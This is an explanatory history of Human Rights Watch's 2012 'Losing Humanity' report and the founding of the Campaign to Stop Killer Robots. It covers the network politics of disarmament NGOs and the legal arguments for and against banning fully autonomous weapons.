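# Human Rights Watch's "Losing Humanity" report and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

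## How autonomous weapons became a cause for disarmament groups, 2004 to 2012

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report in which they called for a treaty banning "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had agreed in New York to campaign for such a ban, and in April 2013 they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch said that these weapons did not yet exist. Academics had been warning about them since 2004, but for most of that time the organisations that specialise in banning weapons took no interest.

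### The human and the loop

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much control a person has over them. With a human in the loop, the machine can select a target and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and fires with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose operator supervises too little to make a difference.

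The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010, had a human in the loop. Its heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away in daylight and alert a command centre, where soldiers could speak to the person and decide whether to fire. The journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that the gun also had an automatic mode. The C-RAM, a land version of the US Navy's Phalanx gun, comes closest to having a human on the loop. The United States deployed it in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies each target, but Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, thought the operator had little more than a veto and half a second to use it.

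Human Rights Watch classed the C-RAM as "automatic" and left it outside its proposed ban, borrowing a distinction from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield. An automatic machine carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. The distinction is not sharp. If a single operator directs a swarm of a hundred aircraft, the operator is nominally on the loop but may in practice be out of it. Sharkey wrote in 2012 that every armed robot then in use still had a person in the loop to apply lethal force, evidently not counting defensive guns like the C-RAM.

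### The rules that already applied

No treaty mentioned autonomous weapons in 2012, so anyone who objected to them had to argue from the general rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Military necessity permits lethal force only to defeat the enemy, which is one reason soldiers may not shoot an opponent who is surrendering. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, people keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" even where no specific rule applies.

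Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the Protocol but also reviews its weapons. Which weapons a state reviews depends on what it counts as new. US military lawyers reportedly decided that the Predator drone needed no new review when it first carried Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed review separately.

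The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law, warned in its 1987 commentary on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I that remote-controlled and sensor-linked weapons were automating the battlefield and leaving soldiers a smaller and smaller role. Nobody built a campaign on that warning, and campaigners in the 1990s concentrated on antipersonnel landmines, a much simpler weapon.

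### Landmines and cluster munitions

In October 1992 six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and the British Mines Advisory Group, formed the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Their coordinator was Jody Williams, whom an American veterans' foundation had hired the year before. The NGOs demanded a total ban because of the harm mines did to civilians, and they cited figures on deaths, amputations and lost farmland. The law also supported their case, because soldiers and children set off mines alike.

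States first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework in Geneva that decides by consensus. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) recount in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that when those talks failed, the campaigners pressed for a separate agreement. By 1996 they had a network of some 600 NGOs in more than 40 countries. Governments concluded the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 1997, the year the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize. Human Rights Watch later said that treaty processes of this kind succeeded partly because they set firm deadlines and made decisions by vote, which stops powerful states from blocking a result.

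The coalition did not disband, and in 2003 most of its members set up the Cluster Munition Coalition to act against bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. At first, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and the British NGO Landmine Action did not want a ban and asked only for a moratorium. According to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, Cluster Munition Coalition coordinator Thomas Nash and the founder of the Mines Advisory Group persuaded the others to support a ban in 2004 and 2005, including Steve Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch. Governments adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008, by which time the Cluster Munition Coalition had about 400 member organisations in some 100 countries.

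By 2008 a small group of people who knew one another well had twice turned humanitarian complaints about a weapon into a treaty. Their method had a weakness when applied to future weapons. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards* that governments had responded to data on landmines and cluster munitions only after armies had used the weapons widely and many civilians had died. There may be no such data for a weapon that is still being designed. Moyes and Nash co-wrote that article in the same year that they took up autonomous weapons, which had no victims.

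### Academics raise the alarm

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who followed the issue from 2007, dates the first academic calls for a norm against autonomous weapons to 2004. More work appeared in 2007, when the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow published an article called "Killer Robots" and Sharkey wrote about automated killers in a magazine for computer scientists. Sharkey also began talking to journalists that year. He told campaigners in 2013 that it had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, recorded the remark in her *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

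In 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. It was a group of academics and, by Sharkey's account, its work was writing papers. None of the four ran an organisation with a field staff or diplomatic contacts.

The next warning came from Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He wrote in 2010 that robotic weapons with less and less human control raised serious concerns, and that these were "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". He asked for urgent attention to the legal and moral questions. By Carpenter's count, no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda as late as the spring of 2011.

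In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the ICRC, discussed automated weapons in a speech at San Remo. Williams came across the subject that year while writing about drones, and in October a Human Rights Watch planning memo listed it. Moyes and Nash also founded a British NGO in 2011, naming it Article 36 after the rule on weapon reviews. In March 2012 it became the first NGO to call for an international ban. In *Killer robots debate gets serious*, it acknowledged that it was building on the academics' work.

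### Gatekeepers or careers?

Carpenter attributes the long silence to what she calls agenda-vetting, in which a few well-connected organisations decide which causes the rest will hear about. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had norms against them, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners had mostly left alone. She argued that the difference depended on whether the organisations at the centre of the network adopted the issue. Having an energetic advocate was not enough to explain it, because the neglected weapons had advocates too. The central organisations' position gives them power because other groups watch them and governments will talk to them.

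In 2009 she also asked leading figures in humanitarian disarmament about autonomous weapons. Many were bemused, and told her that there were worse threats in real wars and that nobody had built these weapons. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that one of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." This was a reasonable judgement about where to spend a small budget in 2009, when people were still dying from mines, but the remark is now out of date. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper written for a conference in November 2026, calls the weapons "already a reality".

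Carpenter credits Kellenberger's speech with making the issue respectable and the Human Rights Watch report with turning it into a cause. Within a month of the report, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. Her theory is more credible because she published it in February 2011, before either event, when autonomous weapons were still one of her examples of neglected issues.

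Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen interpret the same events differently. They think agendas follow the interests of what they call issue-professionals, campaigners with specialised skills and many contacts who move between NGOs and look for the next weapon to which those skills apply. Organisations also compete for "issue-control", since whoever starts a campaign decides how to frame it and whom to invite. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that the large organisations lead, because these often wait and then rush to join to avoid being left out. The ICRC did this with landmines, endorsing a ban only in February 1994, well over a year after the campaign began.

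Their main source on killer robots is Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator and a veteran of the landmine campaign. She told them in 2017 that the October 2011 memo had circulated within the organisation "for about a year with no particular urgency". Article 36 made its call on 5 March 2012, and they write that Human Rights Watch started work on its report soon afterwards. They also deny that Kellenberger's speech was a call to action, since he discussed cyberwarfare and drones first and asked his listeners to consider whether automated systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than existing weapons.

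That reading of the speech is persuasive, but the study's chronology is weaker, and its argument depends on who acted first. If the memo made no progress for about a year, it was still stalled in the autumn of 2012, months after Article 36 had supposedly prompted Human Rights Watch to act. Wareham was recalling events from five years earlier. The study also dates the New York meeting to 17 November, while both Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) place it in October.

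The claim about framing is also questionable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen hold that ICRAC wanted regulation, which would have required the academics' technical knowledge, and that the professionals substituted a ban because they knew how to campaign for one. Yet ICRAC (2013) told governments that it had urged them to discuss prohibition since its founding, and Article 36 described the group's purpose in the same way. *Killer Robots*, Article 36's paper on British policy, also mentions that the NGO's staff were members of ICRAC. This overlap makes it hard to see the call for a ban as a takeover by rivals.

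The study does establish that many of the same people worked on successive disarmament campaigns. It examined six campaigns through interviews, the links between organisations' websites, and the careers that campaigners list on LinkedIn and elsewhere. Of the eight NGOs on the killer robots steering committee at its launch, seven had worked closely on landmines or had leaders who had. The overlap has continued. Most of the fourteen campaigners whom Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed for *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) were working on several disarmament issues at once. This overlap does not reveal a motive, because people who care about civilians in war would also move from mines to cluster bombs to robots, and would also call on colleagues they trusted.

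When campaigners took up autonomous weapons in 2012, two other global campaigns, on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns, were already running. This does not fit the study's own theory that campaigns start when an earlier one ends and frees its staff. Laura Boillot of Article 36 complained to the researchers that three campaigns at once had stretched money and attention thin. Professional convenience is also an unlikely motive, because the campaigners were skilled at showing governments the victims of a weapon, and autonomous weapons had none.

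Carpenter never claimed that network position explains everything. When a reader of her blog suggested that the end of the cluster munition campaign had simply freed people up, she answered that many such factors matter, though often through the ties between issues and organisations. In *Networks in Arms* (2012), written two months after Article 36's call, she had drawn attention to the personal connections of Article 36's founders with Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. The disagreement is therefore only about whether well-connected staff could have launched the campaign without a central organisation behind them.

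Moyes's experience in 2008 offers a partial test. In March of that year, already an experienced campaigner, he expressed interest in pursuing a ban on autonomous weapons once the cluster munition campaign was over. He found little support inside his organisation, and no campaign followed. This favours Carpenter, since Moyes had the interest and the contacts but lacked institutional backing. The events of 2012 are less helpful because Article 36's call and Human Rights Watch's decision came so close together. The coalition agreed to work together in October, before *Losing Humanity* appeared, so the report cannot have recruited its first members, though they all knew that Human Rights Watch was taking part.

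The Human Rights Watch planning papers from October 2011 to the summer of 2012 would be better evidence. If the arms division had approved the project before 5 March, competition with Article 36 cannot have prompted it. If the papers show no action on the memo until that date and then a sudden interest in who would lead, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right about the timing, however one explains the seven years before. Researchers could also ask the NGOs that joined in 2012 whether they agreed to take part when Moyes and Nash called, or only after hearing that Human Rights Watch was taking part.

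## What the Losing Humanity report argued and how critics answered

Bonnie Docherty, who taught at the Harvard clinic and was a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, was the lead author of *Losing Humanity*, according to Harvard Law School. Students from the clinic helped research and write it, and Steve Goose edited it. The 50-page report draws on the laws of war, military planning documents and the work of roboticists who disagreed with one another, chiefly Sharkey and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology.

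"Losing Humanity" asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. It also asked them to review any technology that might lead to such weapons, starting at the earliest stage of development. It asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons.

Since nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon, Docherty cited precursors as evidence of a trend, such as the Phalanx gun, the SGR-1 sentry and the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft. The X-47B was unarmed, but by 2014 it had taken off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one by itself. None of the three chose and killed people unaided, but Docherty inferred that someone would eventually combine their abilities. When the report came out, Human Rights Watch said that many experts expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years and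 some expected it sooner. The ICRC now describes autonomous weapons as a reality, so those who expected them sooner seem to have been right.

Docherty's case against the weapons rested partly on predictions about what machines would be unable to do. Critics concentrated on these predictions, which better machines could prove wrong. Her arguments about responsibility and public conscience would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

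### Distinction

Docherty asked readers to imagine a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the mother's fear and the children's game, but a robot might register only a person running towards it and two others with weapons. She concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians", especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

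The most detailed legal reply came three months later from Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College but wrote in his own name. Schmitt accused Docherty of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even if it infects only soldiers. He argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself for being indiscriminate only if an attacker could never direct it at a military target alone within its intended use. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were not unlawful in themselves under that test in 1991, because Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, although firing them at cities was plainly illegal. By the same reasoning,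 a military could lawfully send a robot that cannot recognise civilians against tanks in a remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping route.

Schmitt is right about the law, and his point refutes the suggestion that existing rules already outlaw the whole class of weapons. It is a weaker objection to the proposed treaty. Cluster bombs can also be used lawfully in an empty desert, but governments banned them because armies did not use them only there. Schmitt himself accepted that a robot intended for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell fighters from civilians, and in cities it would encounter people like the mother and her children.

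He also complained that Docherty expected more of robots than of people. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. These cases show how badly people can judge under stress. They are weaker evidence that a machine could do the whole job, since the computers on the Vincennes only had to measure altitude.

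Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, published in 2014, extended the argument to policing. Police forces might also acquire these robots, and Schmitt's desert example does not apply to police work, which takes place among civilians. Human rights law allows police to kill only if force is necessary to protect life, they have exhausted the alternatives, and the force is proportionate to the threat. An officer judges the threat partly from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and may be able to talk an armed person into giving up. A person facing a robot might not know how to behave and could seem threatening by accident. Human Rights Watch thought it highly unlikely that a robot could meet all three conditions.

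### Proportionality and the ethical governor

Docherty illustrated the problem of judging proportionality with the case of an enemy leader found in a city. Whether an attack is lawful depends on how much the leader matters to the war at that moment and on who is nearby, and both can change quickly. She argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for the unlimited number of situations it might face.

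Arkin had already proposed a way to automate such decisions. His "ethical governor" is software that checks each attack before the robot may fire, in two steps:

1. The governor compares the attack with constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each check has a yes-or-no answer. If the attack breaks any constraint, the robot may not fire. If it breaks none, the robot may proceed only if its orders require the attack.
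2. The governor estimates the military effect of the strike and the likely harm to civilians, combining stored data with what the sensors detect. It permits the robot to fire only if the strike keeps civilian harm to a minimum in relation to the military necessity of the target.

Docherty rejected this because she thought proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data". She also cited Sharkey's view that machines with human-like reasoning, or "strong AI", might remain science fiction for a century. The governor's first step also assumes that a robot can recognise civilians, which was in dispute. Without that ability, the robot could not follow a rule against attacking them.

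Schmitt thought that half of the proportionality calculation, estimating civilian casualties, was already routine. American planners use a standard method that takes account of a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. A robot could make the same estimate. Assessing military advantage is harder, and Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to do it well in the near future. He suggested that a person could set the maximum acceptable civilian harm in advance, for example for an attack on one tank. The robot might then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks.

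Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, proposed a simpler safeguard in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in April 2013. They expected responsible states to begin with hard rules, such as forbidding a robot to fire without human approval if it detects anyone within a set distance of the target. The essay also addressed the proposed ban directly. Their earlier essay, on how the Pentagon should make policy for autonomous weapons and review them, had said little about a ban because Human Rights Watch had not yet called for one, according to the law blog Opinio Juris (2013).

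A rule of this kind answers the point about unlimited situations well, because a robot that holds fire whenever it meets something unfamiliar does not need an instruction for every case. It will miss targets, but it will not kill bystanders as long as it detects them. It is still doubtful whether armies would accept such a restricted weapon when an enemy has a less restricted one. Anderson and Waxman wrote that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", and they expected someone to build and sell a robot that shoots at whatever is shooting, with no regard for civilians nearby. They wanted the United States and its allies to respond by developing shared standards through their own weapon reviews. They doubted that the states most likely to build such robots would accept a treaty, but those states could ignore shared standards too.

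In discussing military necessity, Docherty described a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The robot might not be able to tell whether the person on the ground is dying, slightly hurt or pretending, and might fire again unnecessarily. Schmitt replied that military necessity is a principle underlying all the laws of war, not a separate test. Even if he is right, the robot would still have to recognise when someone is too badly wounded to fight, because another rule protects such people.

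### The predictions in 2026

Anderson and Waxman called objections of this sort "mostly empirical". They thought it quite possible that no autonomous weapon would ever meet the legal standard, but saw no basis in 2013 for ruling one out. Their caution has held up better than Sharkey's estimate of a century. In 2026, general-purpose AI models can interpret video and speech and explain what the people in a scene are probably trying to do, including when a woman is chasing children with toy guns. Human Rights Watch said in 2014 that there was "little prospect" of a robot able to talk someone down. That prediction has held up even less well, since conversation is now one of the things AI does best. A desperate person may still respond better to another human being, as Human Rights Watch also argued, and a robot that can talk may be unable to restrain anyone.

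Understanding a video clip is also much easier than choosing whom to kill in a town. Suppose a town holds 10,000 civilians and 50 fighters, and a robot misjudges one person in a hundred. It would mark about 100 civilians and nearly all the fighters as targets, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilians. Smoke, darkness and an enemy who studies how to deceive it would make errors more frequent. If the enemy jammed its communications, the robot would also have to rely on the computer it carries. Docherty was wrong to treat the limits of machines as close to permanent, but a capable model is not yet evidence that a weapon built on it would be lawful in a city.

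Arkin compares robots with soldiers, who kill civilians out of fear and anger as well as by mistake, and he does not require the robots to be perfect. He has called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he argued that if robots reduced civilian deaths there could be a moral imperative to use them. He compared this argument with Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided munitions in cities. In a published debate, he proposed limiting the robots to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter.

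Arkin was also less enthusiastic about robot weapons than his role in the debate suggests. Before his book on the governor appeared in 2009, he wrote that he did not advocate such weapons and that public discussion might properly lead to a ban. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a summary of one of Arkin's essays, Vaske describes it as an open question whether robots can follow the law as well as soldiers do.

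In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller later set out to compare human soldiers and autonomous weapons directly. They call scholars "techno-pessimists" if they insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law. Docherty's 2012 report comes close to that position. A fair test would show trained soldiers and machines the same scenes, have opponents try to fool both, and count the civilians each targeted. If the machines did clearly better in crowded streets, the argument that they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants would fail even where it is strongest.

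### Accountability

Docherty's argument about responsibility would still apply if the technology improved. A robot might kill civilians in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. A court can convict a commander who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a commander may be unable to foresee what an autonomous robot will do, and cannot punish the robot afterward. The programmer may not have foreseen the act either. Suing the manufacturer is expensive for a victim of war, and American defence contractors are generally immune from claims over the design of weapons. The robot itself cannot be punished in any meaningful way because it cannot suffer.

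Schmitt called this a false premise, because people decide how to program a robot and where to send it. Anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who sends a robot into a crowded area when it cannot recognise civilians commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a superior who orders it. But all of Schmitt's examples involve someone who knew or should have known what would happen. Human Rights Watch accepts that courts could punish people who use the weapons with criminal intent. The difficult case is one in which a commander sends out a tested robot in good faith and it kills a family for reasons nobody foresaw. Human Rights Watch and the clinic examined such cases in a later report, *Mind the Gap* (2015), and concluded that neither criminal law nor civil suits would reliably hold anyone to account.

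Victims of a human soldier's honest and reasonable mistake already have no culprit, because such a mistake is not a war crime. With robots, there may also be no culprit for deliberate killings. A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but if a robot does the same thing, the killing may count as a malfunction. More advanced AI could make this worse, because people find it harder to predict a machine that works out its own solutions.

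Anderson and Waxman thought that Human Rights Watch relied too heavily on criminal trials. They argued that the law protects civilians mostly by binding each side in a war as a whole, through its planning and rules of engagement, and that a state can answer for its robots as it does for its troops. They also noted that computer code leaves a record of decisions that would otherwise exist only in someone's mind. They would not give up a real reduction in deaths to make sure that there is always a person to blame. This is a reasonable trade if the reduction is large and has been measured, but nobody had measured it in 2013, and Anderson and Waxman said that they were assuming there would be gains.

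### Compassion, conscience and dignity

Docherty feared that using robots would remove human emotion, which restrains killing independently of the law. Soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, and troops may turn on a dictator who orders them to fire on their own people. Schmitt replied that in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur, emotion had not prevented atrocities and was a major cause of them. Nobody knows whether emotion prevents more atrocities than it causes across all wars. But Schmitt's reply does not address the point about dictators. A government that owns the robots also controls their programming, including any ethical governor, and the robots would not desert.

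She also argued that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers, and that civilians would then suffer more of the harm. Anderson and Waxman replied that critics had said the same of drones and high-altitude bombing. They thought it wrong to withhold protection from soldiers and civilians to restrain politicians, because that treats the people at risk as hostages. Their reply undermines the argument as a reason to single out autonomous weapons, since the same argument would apply to body armour.

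In discussing the Martens Clause, Docherty cited a survey by Arkin in which people expressed unease about robots that kill. Schmitt regarded the clause as a fallback for cases that no treaty covers, and thought existing treaties left very few such cases. But he also quoted the International Court of Justice, which had found the clause effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. The weaker part of Docherty's argument was the evidence, since a single survey is weak support for claims about the public conscience. Public opinion may also change. Anderson and Waxman predicted that people used to driverless cars would come to expect similar technology in war if they thought it safer.

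Some opponents of the weapons thought that Docherty had used the wrong argument against them. On the day the report appeared, a reader of Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva complained of its "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do". The reader wanted to ban the weapons, but predicted that an argument about civilian casualties would lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment. The reader thought it would be stronger to argue that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. Carpenter answered that campaigners choose the arguments most likely to persuade their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians. That explains the choice of argument, but the reader was right that an argument based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve.

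In 2014 Human Rights Watch gave more room to the moral objection, arguing that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, and that letting it decide to kill therefore conflicts with human dignity. An artillery shell cannot understand these things either, so the objection has to be to letting a machine make the decision. Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC, tried to explain why that is wrong in *Robots and respect* (2016). He granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted, but still thought it wrong because the duty to distinguish between people in war rests on respect for them as well as on the number of deaths. Anderson and Waxman had already rejected any such principle, holding that what matters morally is how reliably a fighter, human or machine, obeys the law.

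The disagreement has outlasted the technical predictions. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defended the potential of the weapons against three academic critics. In the same year Human Rights Watch and the clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which kept the arguments about life, remedy and dignity and added privacy, peaceful assembly and discrimination. Engineers might reduce some of these problems, such as bias in the data used to pick out targets, but they cannot remove the objection based on dignity. Anyone who bases a ban on dignity must therefore be willing to keep the ban even if robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Docherty did not face that choice in 2012 because she expected robots to kill more civilians.

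## How the coalition was formed and launched

Docherty was still finishing *Losing Humanity* when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited about a dozen activists to New York to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, as Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton*, an article she wrote after stepping down as coordinator. On 19 October representatives of seven organisations agreed to campaign together for a ban, with their organisations as the steering committee. Human Rights Watch released the report on 19 November.

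Seven groups agreed on a steering committee at an invitation-only meeting in October 2012, a month before the report came out. Because the report was public and the meeting was not, the coalition can appear to have formed around the report. Human Rights Watch's (2013) press release for the campaign's London launch described the report but left out the meeting, and Landmine Monitor's biography *Stephen Goose* puts the founding in 2013. Williams may have added to the confusion. The day after the report came out, she told the American news programme Democracy Now! that campaigners were "already working to bring together organizations to create a steering committee", although the seven groups had already agreed on one. She may have been thinking of groups that had yet to join. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, joined soon after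 the meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*.

The report and the coalition took shape at the same time. Researchers at Human Rights Watch interviewed Sharkey by telephone on 6 September and were still consulting web pages on 30 October, eleven days after the New York meeting. Sharkey reviewed the technical parts of the report and Williams commented on it, and each chaired one of the founding organisations. The founders therefore agreed to campaign before the report was finished, though some of them already knew about it.

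Human Rights Watch gave them another reason to be in New York that week by holding a Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit on 20 and 21 October, timed for the 20th anniversary of the landmine campaign. Over ninety people attended, according to UNODA (2012), the UN's disarmament office. Article 36's *Campaigners meet to discuss disarmament as humanitarian action* (2012) lists six of the seven founding organisations as participants, along with the president of the seventh, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. ICRAC represented the issue of robot weapons, alongside campaigns on nuclear, chemical, biological and uranium weapons.

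Asaro said in London the following April that he and his fellow academics had only "a very sketchy idea of what NGOs were all about" when they founded ICRAC. They knew from the landmine treaty that they would need NGOs, and since the summit he had been surprised by how sophisticated the NGOs were.

### Williams and Wareham

Williams had built a coalition before, to campaign against landmines. She told Democracy Now! that the landmine campaign began with two organisations, one German and one American, and that she was its only staff member. She then approached groups that already dealt with mines, such as Human Rights Watch, which had documented the harm, and Handicap International, which worked with amputees. The campaign and Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In 2006 she and five other women who had won the prize set up the Nobel Women's Initiative.

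Williams called for a ban on autonomous weapons in the spring of 2011, a year before Article 36 did. Her *Borderless Battlefield* (2011) was mainly about American drone strikes and their legality, and turned to fully autonomous weapons only in the last few pages. She quoted Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, who thought the moral risks of unmanned weapons required officials to be better informed and more closely monitored. Williams thought this did not go far enough for weapons with no human in the loop. She wrote that they "should be banned outright", before they reached the world market and started an arms race. She also asked what law could control a robot whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, and whether anyone would bring it before a military tribunal. Docherty later developed the same point about accountability at length.

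Few disarmament campaigners are likely to have read the article, which appeared in a journal of intelligence ethics, so her lobbying probably mattered more. She told the London conference that learning about the research had made her determined to talk to NGOs about a joint campaign, and that she knew who the "likely suspects" were. Human Rights Watch thanked her in *Losing Humanity* "for encouraging us to undertake work on this issue".

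This acknowledgement is relevant to the dispute over whether Article 36 prompted Human Rights Watch to act. Human Rights Watch had at least one other prompt, from Williams, an old ally with no rival organisation to promote on arms issues. But the acknowledgement does not indicate when she spoke to the arms division, so it cannot settle who acted first.

Wareham's recollections do not settle the question either. In 2017 she remembered little urgency about the planning memo. In 2020 she told Collective 20, a group of activist writers, that autonomous weapons had been on the arms division's list for years but that the division had lacked the money and time, and that in 2011 "we were watching developments with growing horror". Staff may have been horrified while their organisation was slow to act. The 2017 account is less flattering to Human Rights Watch, which is a reason to give it more weight.

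Wareham, a New Zealander, had learned campaign work from Williams. After a year as a parliamentary researcher, she helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. In 1998 she joined Human Rights Watch, where she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, through which NGOs around the world check whether governments are keeping to the landmine treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she worked on the cluster munition treaty for Oxfam New Zealand. She moved back to the United States in 2012 and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until March 2021 while on the staff of Human Rights Watch.

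She later described starting "from scratch", with no allies, money, staff or website. The campaign did have to build its public presence from nothing, but "no allies" is an overstatement, because founders such as Goose, Nash and Moyes had already helped to win treaties on landmines or cluster munitions.

### The steering committee

Nine organisations sat on the steering committee by the launch, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen counted eight.

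| Organisation | What it brought |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | The coordinator, legal research and experience of three earlier weapons bans |
| Article 36 (UK) | Knowledge of British policy; organised the London launch |
| ICRAC | Expertise in robotics, physics and philosophy |
| Mines Action Canada | A coalition of more than 35 Canadian NGOs, with experience of national campaigning |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | The prestige of Williams and her fellow laureates |
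| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | A disarmament department that had co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | A long-standing commitment to eliminating weapons of mass destruction |
| Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | Experience of persuading Japan to join the landmine treaty |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | A women's peace organisation, the world's oldest |

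In May 2011, before *Losing Humanity* came out, IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare. The campaign described *Losing Humanity* as the first in-depth NGO report specifically on fully autonomous weapons.

Sharkey and his colleagues at ICRAC gave the coalition's lawyers and landmine campaigners the technical authority they lacked on the limits of computers. Only NGOs could join the coalition, so the committee later told individual roboticists and ethicists to join ICRAC. Mines Action Canada drew on Canada's part in the landmine treaty. Its director, Paul Hannon, said in the organisation's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) that the lesson of that treaty was not to wait for a global crisis before acting. From 2018 the organisation also handled the campaign's money.

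The committee agreed on its rules at the launch and revised them from time to time. Under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), members decided by consensus if they could, and otherwise by a simple majority of those present. In-person decisions required more than half of the committee to attend. In decisions by email, silence counted as assent. Wareham had already recorded in 2013 that "silence is consent", so that rule was there from the start, but the majority vote may have been added later.

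Unlike a government in the CCW, a single member could not easily hold up the rest. Because silence counted as agreement, a busy organisation that did not answer its email was taken to have approved a proposal. This also gave influence to whoever drafted the proposals, often Wareham, and it suited a coalition whose members had other campaigns to run.

The committee approved new members, the budget and anything published in the campaign's name. It charged no joining fee, saw little need for a chair and did not register the campaign as a legal entity. Companies, think tanks and politicians could endorse the ban but could not join the campaign.

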